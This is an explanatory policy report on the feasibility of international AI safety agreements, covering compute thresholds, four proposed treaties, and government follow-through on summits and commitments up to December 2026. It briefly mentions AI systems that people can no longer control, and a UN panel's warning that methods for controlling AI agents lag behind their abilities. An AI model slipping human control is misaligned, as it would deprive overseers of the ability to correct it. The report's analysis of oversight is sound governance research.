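# Can Governments Carry Out Ambitious International AI Safety Recommendations?

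## What does it mean for an AI safety recommendation to be feasible?

International AI safety recommendations are proposals for what governments should do together about AI. Most concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. The proposals range from shared statements of principle to a worldwide halt on development. The dangers they address include people using AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and AI systems that people can no longer control.

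*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals that had appeared since 2023 and found three reasons not to leave AI safety to each country alone. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance with a rule probably takes several countries. The harms cross borders. And without a common rule, competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. Competition also makes a common rule hard to get, because a government that fears losing a race has a reason to want everyone to slow down, but the same fear makes it reluctant to go first.

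Any rule needs a way to identify the models it covers. Most proposals use compute, the computing work that goes into training a model, measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act has a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had one of 10<sup>26</sup>. The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues compare generally set lower thresholds, between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would take nearly four months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Compute thresholds are appealing largely because governments can detect, count and withhold chips in such quantities. Models trained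 with more compute also tend to be more capable, but this is only an observed pattern, so a threshold works as a first filter rather than a measure of danger.

### From principles to a halt

The recommendations form a ladder, here from the least demanding to the most:

1. Shared principles: governments endorse broad aims, as in the AI Principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019.
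2. Scientific reports: experts write a common account of the risks, as in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which had contributors from 33 countries.
3. Incident warnings: governments tell one another quickly when an AI system does serious harm or nearly does.
4. Joint testing: several countries' AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks, examine the same models and compare results.
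5. Mandatory audits: developers above a threshold must open their models, security and management to outside inspectors, and an authority can order them to stop.
6. Compute limits: states forbid training runs above a fixed number of FLOP, or reserve them for an international laboratory.
7. A halt: states stop the development of more capable models until some condition holds.

States can carry out the lower four rungs through political commitments, which are public promises without legal force. A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law, but it need not be ambitious. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, is near the bottom of the ladder because its duties are so broad. The ambitious recommendations are the top three rungs, where states would accept binding limits on advanced AI, with outside checks and penalties.

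### Feasible for whom, and by when?

Critics often dismiss the most ambitious recommendations as infeasible. Philosophers who study feasibility have mainly found that such claims are usually incomplete. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, treat feasibility as a relation between agents, the actions they might take, the outcomes they pursue and the historical setting. "A halt is infeasible" has no definite meaning until someone specifies who would try to bring about a halt, by what means and by what date.

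Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, puts the idea in two formulas. The first gives a yes or a no:

$$BF(O) \text{ if and only if } \exists A:\; P(O \mid A) > 0$$

An outcome *O* is feasible if some agent has an available action *A* that gives *O* any chance at all. Very little in politics fails this test, so it does little work. The second formula gives a degree:

$$SF(O) = P(O \mid \max A)$$

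A recommendation's feasibility is the chance of achieving its outcome if the agent takes the best action available. To use invented numbers, a halt to AI development might score 0.02 and a shared incident hotline 0.7. A government can weigh these chances against how much good each outcome would do, so one with a low score may still be worth pursuing if its benefits are large enough.

Hard constraints determine whether a recommendation is possible at all. Some are permanent, such as logic and the laws of physics. Others are temporary. A budget or workforce at its absolute limit stops a project this year, but perhaps not in five years. If nobody has built a device that detects hidden training runs, no government can install one in 2026, but a government could pay for the research and install one later. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, entrenched institutions, culture and other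 people's motives, make success less likely but don't rule it out.

The philosopher David Wiens objects that this division is false, because money, institutions and motivation are limited too. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that some financial or institutional limits are hard and others soft, and that the relevant stock is the one available to the particular agent, not to the world. That seems right but incomplete. Wiens also argues that two outcomes may each be achievable alone but not together, which matters more for AI. If few people know how to test frontier models, a government might be able to staff joint testing or mandatory audits but not both.

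### Unwilling and unable

In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood reports a test from earlier work with Geoffrey Brennan, under which an action is feasible if the actor would be reasonably likely to succeed by trying. This is a better test than whether the actor is likely to do it, because an unlikely act can still be feasible. Australia, for example, could invade Tuvalu but almost certainly won't. A government that has the legal power to stop its AI companies but prefers not to is unwilling, while one that would try but fail because it lacks the tools, staff or legal powers is unable. Diplomacy, evidence and public pressure may persuade an unwilling government, but they don't help an unable one, which needs engineers, money and legislation.

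Whether reluctance makes a recommendation less feasible depends on who is trying to carry it out. In Lawford-Smith's account, an actor's own reluctance never makes something less feasible for that actor, but other actors' reluctance does. For example, Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans emigrate, but because he won't, Australia can hardly take them in. Similarly, American reluctance to halt work at American laboratories makes a halt far less feasible for Britain to bring about, but no less feasible for the United States. The same distinction applies within a state. A US president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so senators' opposition is an obstacle for the president, but if the United States is treated as a single actor, that opposition is part of its own unwillingness. People who argue over whether Washington "can't" or "won't" do something are sometimes talking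 about different actors.

Wiens, in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, objects that the phrase "if it tried" hides whatever stops an actor from trying. Southwood gives the example of a champion swimmer with a phobia of jellyfish, who would easily save a drowning stranger if he could make himself enter the water. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, sorts such cases by whether any conceivable incentive would persuade the agent to act. If one would, the agent is unwilling; if none would, the agent is unable, like a person too exhausted to stay awake for any reward. By that standard, most governments that refuse limits on AI are unwilling, since a disaster or a credible matching offer from a rival could plausibly change their minds. But the standard is generous (Stemplowska lets even immortality count as an incentive), so knowing that a government is able to act in this sense is little help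 in predicting what it will do.

Joint action brings a difficulty that neither word covers. Stemplowska imagines two people in separate rooms, each with a row of 1,000 numbered buttons, who will save a life only if both press the same number. Both are willing, and each can press any button, but saving the life is not feasible for them because they cannot communicate. With a telephone, they could do it easily. Much of what an international agreement provides is a similar means of coordinating, through a common rule, a date and a channel for communication. Rival states face a harder problem than the two people, because they may want different things and have reason to lie about what they have done. They may therefore also need a way to verify each other's actions.

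Judgments of infeasibility go wrong in ways that Southwood describes. People call a thing infeasible because they think it unlikely, or because they think it wrong. Or they quietly swap in a harder version: a carbon-neutral economy looks infeasible to someone who is really picturing one without higher petrol prices. A halt on AI development invites the same swap, if the halt in mind is one that costs no company any revenue. These mistakes matter because of what the verdict does. In Southwood's later paper, *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, its job is to determine which options are worth deliberating about at all, so a mistaken "infeasible" can remove a proposal before anyone has weighed it. (Whether campaigners should urge what governments cannot yet do is a separate argument.)

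### Rating a measure on separate dimensions

The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates the feasibility of options for adapting to climate change on six dimensions: economic, technological, institutional, socio-cultural, environmental and geophysical. It scores each option high, medium or low on each dimension, then gives it an overall rating with a level of confidence. A dash means the evidence is thin or missing. One set of ratings covers the near term and warming of up to 1.5°C, and the IPCC warns that feasibility may change beyond that.

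The scheme has not ended the dispute over the concept. Jewell and Cherp note in *The feasibility of climate action* that scholars still disagree on how to define or assess feasibility, and they settle for "do-able under realistic assumptions". *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (2020) more usefully suggests comparing the cost of an action with the capacity of the relevant actors to bear it. Southwood would object that an action can be costly without being infeasible. The two views are reasonably compatible if a cost beyond an actor's capacity counts as inability, and refusal to bear a cost within its capacity counts as unwillingness.

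Three dimensions of feasibility matter most for AI agreements. Technical feasibility is whether the necessary tools and knowledge exist or could exist in time. Administrative feasibility is whether states have the staff, money and legal powers to carry out a measure. The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I* defines a similar concept in its glossary, governance capacity, as the ability to plan, coordinate, fund, implement, evaluate and adjust policies. Political feasibility is whether the governments whose consent a measure needs would agree to it and keep to it, so it depends mainly on willingness, whereas the other two depend on ability.

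For example, a modest measure would require developers to tell their government about any training run that uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A single country could adopt this rule alone, or two rivals could adopt it together and exchange the reports. The ratings below are rough judgments about what could be working by the end of 2028.

| | One country alone | Two rivals together |
|---|---|---|
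| Technical | High | Low to medium |
| Political | Medium | Low |
| Administrative | High | Medium |

For one country, a rule that developers must report their training compute is technically simple, since the calculation is little more than arithmetic. A developer multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they reach and the running time. Experts disagree about whether to include the compute used to improve a model after its main training, but a regulator can pick a convention. To administer the rule, a government needs an office, a form and the power to punish false answers. The rule is less feasible politically. The 2023 US executive order included such a requirement and lasted less than fifteen months. Lawford-Smith counts an action as a means to an outcome only if the result would be more or less stable, and by that standard a rule that the next president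 can cancel rates no higher than medium for political feasibility.

The technical rating falls when a rival is involved, even though the arithmetic stays the same. Each government can question its own companies under penalty of law but not the other side's, so it needs an independent way to detect a run that the other side left out. The administrative demands also grow because the two governments need a secure channel and a procedure for disputes, but states know how to set up both. The political rating falls furthest below what a working agreement needs. Each side's reluctance is now an obstacle for the other, and an honest report shows a competitor how far ahead or behind the sender is.

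For agreements of this sort, the lowest rating matters more than any combined rating, because an exchange between two rivals cannot happen if either refuses to join, however good the office that would run it. Averaging the right-hand column would give a rating between low and medium, which overstates feasibility. The ratings also depend on one another. Each side is reluctant partly because it fears the other will cheat, so better ways of detecting hidden runs might raise the political rating as well as the technical one. Hiring more staff to process the forms would not reduce that fear.

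## What would the most ambitious proposals require governments to do?

Four detailed proposals show what mandatory audits, compute limits or a halt would involve. Each would need both the United States and China to take part.

- *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Andrea Miotti and three colleagues wrote for the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models.
- The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 would let companies develop models above a compute threshold unless government testers judge the risk unacceptable.
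- The MIRI draft is a 15-article agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. Its drafters, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to postpone superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, for decades if necessary.
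- Plan A is the deal at the centre of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that a forecasting group published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China reach the deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

### Limiting training

The MIRI draft would require states to forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer must open its code and data to the agreement's technical body, use only methods from an approved list, and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre. Smaller runs need no permission. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change these limits for thirty days. The change then lapses unless the agreement's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, approves it.

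These limits would forbid some of what companies already do. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took three times the permitted compute to train, and that 50 to 100 models were over the limit by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many such models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so governments could not recall them. The draft therefore separately limits post-training, which is further training of an existing model, to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. People could keep using the old models but could not improve them much.

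The conditional treaty would let AI safety institutes choose the threshold instead of fixing a ceiling. Above that threshold, they or other public bodies would test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. Institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a stated level. The US nuclear regulator, for example, aims for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core.

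Scholefield and colleagues do not settle how certain institutes must be about a model's risk before states have to pause development. They want institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require states to pause when institutes determine that it does. Institutes could be unable to reach either conclusion about many models, because the UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty would come close to halting development if doubt were enough to stop a model, but most development would probably continue if institutes had to prove danger first.

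It also matters which country's institute decides. Deep access to a model may require security clearance, so an institute may be able to test only models developed in its own country, and other countries would have to accept its results. The United States and China would then each rely on the other country's testers to stop that country's models. China had no single official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, but five organisations did similar work. The MIRI draft avoids this difficulty by requiring both countries' inspectors to approve a run.

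Under *A Narrow Path*, national regulators would license training, largely by the amount of compute involved, and would allow a company to release a model only with a valid safety case. Plan A would limit the pace of progress by forbidding the very rapid advances that could follow once AI systems do most AI research themselves. Companies in several countries would therefore approach superintelligence slowly and in view of one another. In its scenario, progress almost stops around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at nearly every task.

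### Finding chips and inspecting data centres

To enforce a limit on training, a government must know where the chips are. The MIRI draft covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state has 120 days to locate every such cluster, list it and bring it into a declared facility. It must then update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but smaller clusters may have to move.

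The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a cluster just small enough to escape the rules could therefore complete a training run that requires permission, but would struggle to finish a prohibited one.

Small clusters are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to locate sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that finding sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Under their timetable, inspectors would monitor the largest sites on the first day and every cluster of more than 100 chips by day 100, but would have two years to reach the rest. They therefore don't expect states to fully meet the agreement's 120-day deadline. Missing it may do little harm,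 since most chips are in large data centres, but it would put honest governments in breach of the agreement within months.

Plan A sets a similar task. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The governments would then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could visit. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5% would be 150,000, enough to complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under two hours if someone gathered them in one place. Smuggling makes the search harder. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

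Inspectors must also learn what the chips are doing. The equipment to monitor Plan A's data centres would take one or two years to prepare, according to *Introducing Plan A*. Scher and colleagues think secure controls built into the chips would take two to five years, so their draft begins by giving inspectors continuous access to the sites. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

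The MIRI draft extends these duties to chip factories. States must stop production wherever inspectors cannot track the output, and they may not sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement without special permission. Taiwan is indispensable because its company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI. Taiwan could not easily join a treaty alongside China, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

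The conditional treaty would demand less. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would check their customers' identities and report how much each customer uses, and chip sellers would report their sales. Governments would look for gaps using customs records, financial data, satellite images and inspections. *A Narrow Path* would also require cloud companies to report on their customers, as well as to install a way to shut down a customer's work, and it would put controls into the chips.

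### Banning research or publishing it

A limit on compute gets weaker as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. They conclude that governments must restrict research as well.

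The draft would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run over many distant sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. An international office would sort this research into work that states must supervise and work that they must ban. States could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Each government would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish those who break them. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, so the number of people governments would have to oversee depends heavily on which research the office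 restricts.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. The AI Futures Project wants governments to make all AI research public so that every country can see what is going on and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. Plan A would require a researcher who found a much cheaper way to train a general-purpose model to publish it, while the MIRI draft would forbid publication. Governments could not adopt both plans at once, and starting with Plan A would probably weaken the MIRI draft as a fallback, because published methods cannot be withdrawn.

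The other two proposals would restrict researchers less. *A Narrow Path* would forbid work on AI systems that improve themselves. Scholefield and colleagues would leave research unrestricted and have the resulting AI systems tested.

### Punishing violators

The MIRI draft has the harshest penalties. A state that breaks the agreement could face closer monitoring, the loss of its AI hardware, or sanctions. If milder measures fail, or in an emergency, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. This also applies to projects in countries that never signed. The attacking state must explain itself publicly and stop once the danger has passed, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A state may leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but must first give up or disable its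 large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

These penalties are weakest against the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. They are the only members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so either can block any decision. Each could veto a short-notice inspection on its own territory or a formal finding that it had cheated. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and on the threat of acting alone. Scher and colleagues point out that Cold War arms treaties also left much of the checking to the two rivals. However, the council could still act against smaller countries, which may make them less willing to join.

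Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's AI chips if the deal breaks down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of an existing deterrence proposal in which rivals sabotage one another's dangerous AI projects. But such a threat does not settle everyday disagreements, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make computing visible to governments but includes no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on how fast to proceed.

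*A Narrow Path* directs enforcement mainly at companies and individuals. Regulators could stop a training run, permanently cancel a licence, prosecute staff, or dissolve a company and auction its assets. Under the conditional treaty, states are responsible for enforcing a pause, but Scholefield and colleagues list no penalty for a state that refuses to do so. They rely more on access to trade and a share of AI's benefits to attract and keep members.

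### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They list its drawbacks: the world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing, though Scher and colleagues think an unregulated race is more likely to end in tyranny. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to stop progress.

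They expect leaders to find the will to act once they understand the danger, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough. This is the weakest part of their case. A leader could accept that the danger is real but think the chance is much lower than 10%, or be more afraid that a rival would cheat. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, gives a better answer, which is that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support changes their minds. But nobody can plan when a crisis will happen, and the MIRI draft depends on timing.

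The drafters think their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025. They warn that it would fail if someone found a way to build superintelligence with few chips. The plan also assumes that AI systems already in use cannot do much to advance superintelligence, which the drafters judged to be broadly true in August 2025. Once the systems in use can do so, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. The drafters expect controls on use to be far more invasive. Delay therefore makes the agreement harder to carry out, even if it makes governments more willing to sign.

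The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Even in the scenario, governments carry it out imperfectly and only just in time. A day after Plan A's release, Larsen acknowledged in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) that the team still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. Team members had different intuitions, particularly about secret AI projects. Much of the necessary equipment is unfinished. Larsen wants engineers to develop devices that restrict existing chips to running models, audits that protect private data, and possibly lie detectors. The reforms under consideration for the US government range from easier hiring of technical staff to constitutional amendments.

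In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks the AI 2040 plan requires each country to have the best features of both political systems. The United States would have to direct companies and infrastructure as China does, and China would have to accept independent audits and truthfully disclose military-linked work. If he is right, frightened leaders might sincerely agree to the deal and then find they could not carry it out.

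Scholefield and colleagues admit that their treaty may require the public and policymakers to see the risk differently, and that people may respond only after AI has caused concrete harm. They therefore want companies to report such incidents now. They also concede that nobody knows how to test models reliably and that chip-based monitoring needs more research. But governments could introduce security audits and identity checks for cloud customers before either problem is solved.

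*A Narrow Path* requires safety cases. In an earlier paper, published in 2023 and discussed by Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Akash Wasil argued that developers should ideally prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions. They acknowledged that no developer can do this yet and suggested that broader risk assessments might have to suffice.

### How *A Narrow Path* might fail in China

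A critic looked for ways the 20-year moratorium could fail in China's political system. The plan calls for regulators who are independent of politicians, but China's regulators answer to the Communist Party. In 2020, for example, they stopped the finance company Ant Group from selling shares to the public after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation and alarmed the central authorities. The case shows that Chinese regulators are not independent, but also that they can quickly restrain a powerful company when the leadership wants them to. So their lack of independence is mainly a problem if the leadership itself doesn't want to comply.

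Local officials could undermine the moratorium even if Beijing wanted to comply. They gain from investment and growth, and may protect an AI company that brings both. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. The cheating declined only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

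Companies might deceive regulators without government help. The critic imagines a laboratory that trains several models, each below the licensing threshold, and combines them into a more capable one while its internal review board certifies that nothing is wrong. This could happen anywhere, but the critic thinks it is more likely in China because competition there is fierce and internal oversight is weak. The shopping company Pinduoduo, for instance, built apps that exploited flaws in the Android operating system to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps.

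The largest danger is that China's leaders later decide to break the agreement. While China depends on foreign chips, it has a reason to keep to an agreement that preserves its access to them. Once it can make enough advanced chips itself, it loses that reason and could begin a secret project. The same reasoning applies to the United States, which already has less to lose by leaving. *A Narrow Path* addresses defection only in its second phase, after the treaty system is in place.

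These failures need different remedies. If local officials and companies evade the rules, a willing government could be unable to comply. Central inspectors, international technical support or the Party committees inside companies might help. China's civil nuclear industry is an encouraging precedent, since international inspectors work there alongside agencies that the Party controls. Beijing could also decide that it no longer wants to comply, so the critic recommends sanctions for leaving and rewards for staying from the start, including access to advanced chips and safety-tested models. The critic does not think agreement with China is impossible, and suspects that the United States and its AI companies may currently be the bigger obstacle.

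The four proposals would give governments these main duties:

| Duty | *A Narrow Path* | Conditional treaty | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find chips | Make cloud companies report customers; put controls in chips | Collect reports from cloud companies and chip sellers; check trade and financial data | Locate all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and bring them into declared sites | Trace nearly all chips and move them to licensed data centres |
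| Inspect sites | Have national regulators check developers | Audit developers; inspect data centres | Admit foreign inspectors continuously; allow up to 20 short-notice inspections a year | Admit the other side's auditors |
| Restrict research | Forbid work on self-improving AI | No duty | Ban or supervise work on stronger general AI and better AI chips | Make AI research public; prevent very rapid AI-driven progress |
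| Punish violators | Cancel licences, prosecute staff, dissolve companies | Pause dangerous models; no listed penalty for states | Impose sanctions; use sabotage or military force as a last resort | Threaten to destroy the other side's AI chips |

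## How much of what governments were urged to do have they done?

Governments have carried out many of the modest recommendations from researchers and campaigners, but none of the ambitious ones. Since 2023 they have set up scientific panels, testing institutes and regular meetings, and have obtained promises from companies. They have made no international agreement that limits how powerful an AI model may be or lets outsiders stop one.

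| Recommendation | What governments adopted | What had followed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science jointly | An international report; a UN panel | Both groups of experts have published |
| Make developers set limits on severe risks | Voluntary promises from companies | Most signatories published frameworks, usually vague ones |
| Agree on common risk thresholds | A promise by 27 countries to develop them | No common thresholds |
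| Let testing institutes stop dangerous models | A network of institutes without that power | Tests that depend on companies' consent |
| Bind states by treaty | A Council of Europe convention with broad duties | One ratification; not in force |
| Agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Nothing | No agreement |
| Cap compute or halt development | Nothing | No agreement |

### Four summits

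Governments have faced ambitious demands on AI safety since diplomacy on the subject began. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and governments to impose the pause if laboratories refused. Later that year Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty to cap training compute worldwide. According to Scholefield and colleagues, its members would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap.

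Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed a declaration accepting that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They set no limits, but they promised to study the risks together and largely did so. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired an international scientific report, which appeared in draft six months after the summit and in full in January 2025.

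The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to setting a rule about dangerous models. Ministers from 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* calls this the first such agreement. But governments never produced the thresholds, and each company still sets its own.

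The United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most, both signed at Bletchley, but neither of the next two texts had both signatures. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, reports that China did not sign the leaders' declaration in Seoul but did sign the one in Paris in February 2025. The United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris.

Safety also became one topic among many at the meetings. Paris hosted an "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi, in February 2026, an "AI Impact Summit", whose declaration was no more binding than the earlier ones. The G7, a club of rich democracies, made a similar shift at its June 2026 summit in France. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting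 children online. They did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's own scheme for getting developers to report on how they manage risk.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies made the firmest promises in Seoul. Sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, explaining how they would measure severe risks and what level of risk they would find intolerable. According to a UK government press release, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds. The law firm Freshfields thought it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies had joined. Four more companies signed later.

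How many companies kept the promise depends on how strictly one counts. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, included frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories by early 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit, so the summit prompted nine at most. Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices, and IBM had only summarised its existing practices. The other six had published nothing, including the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made a domestic pledge to assess the safety of their models before release, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

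A civil society group that tracked the original sixteen was harsher. It judged that six had fully met the commitments by the deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). (The ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency.)

Neither count is a good measure of the frameworks' quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are much tougher than anything the companies agreed to in Seoul. The researchers also assessed only the documents, so the scores don't measure how careful the companies are in practice or whether they follow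 their frameworks.

Their most important finding, for anyone hoping to build on voluntary promises, is that most companies have hedged the promise to stop. In Seoul, companies promised unconditionally to stop if they could not control a severe risk. In their frameworks, most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and leave unclear who has the final say. Several measure their risk relative to competitors, so they would not break their promises if the whole industry became less careful. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. The frameworks were meant to define how much risk each company would accept, but every company scored below 25% on this.

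Other voluntary promises have a similar record. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft.

Still, the Seoul promises led legislators to adopt the same format, an effect the scores don't measure. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York passed a similar law in December 2025. The EU's code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, also calls for a framework. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. For example,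 it would be hard to penalize a company for failing to pause if its framework promised only to "consider" pausing.

All three of these laws are domestic, and two are state laws. The US federal government has continued to rely on promises. In September 2026, Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described the latest one.

### Testing institutes without the power to stop anyone

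Governments have built the AI safety institutes that the conditional treaty would rely on, but have not given them authority to pause development. By early 2025 Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada each had one or something similar, and governments had agreed in Seoul to connect them in a network. Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names.

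The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can test models before release because companies let it. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, so it now has access to models from nearly all the leading American developers. This is real progress, because the hardest precondition for joint testing is that someone in government has seen the model.

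A month later President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives the institute's parent agency only a consulting role. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not specify what the government should do with the 30 days beyond deciding whether the model belongs on a classified list. They could not tell whether the new scheme would be connected to the institute's testing or run separately.

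### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It is the only item on the list of adopted texts that would bind states by treaty. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, among them the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, at a ministers' meeting in Moldova on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

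The convention is therefore not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including three that are member states.

Even then, the convention would require little of AI developers. Each party can either apply the convention's duties to private companies directly or deal with companies through other measures. Norway chose to apply them, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU took twenty months to ratify, even though ratifying probably required very little of it, since it declared that it would apply the duties through its existing AI Act.

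The United States and China, the countries that matter most for frontier AI, are also not parties to the convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has not signed. The UN's scientific panel on AI reports that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. A convention in force without them would cover at most about a tenth of that computing power.

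### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, and the United Nations General Assembly then set up both. The panel has 40 members and presented its first report in July 2026. The dialogue held its first session in Geneva that same week. The session was open to delegates from all 193 member states, making it the first international forum on AI to include them all.

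Neither body can decide anything. The panel warns in its report that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, and that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' abilities. But its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, refused to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Both had already signed a public appeal for enforceable red lines. Their restraint as co-chairs may help the panel keep governments' trust, but it also means no UN body has put an ambitious recommendation to member states.

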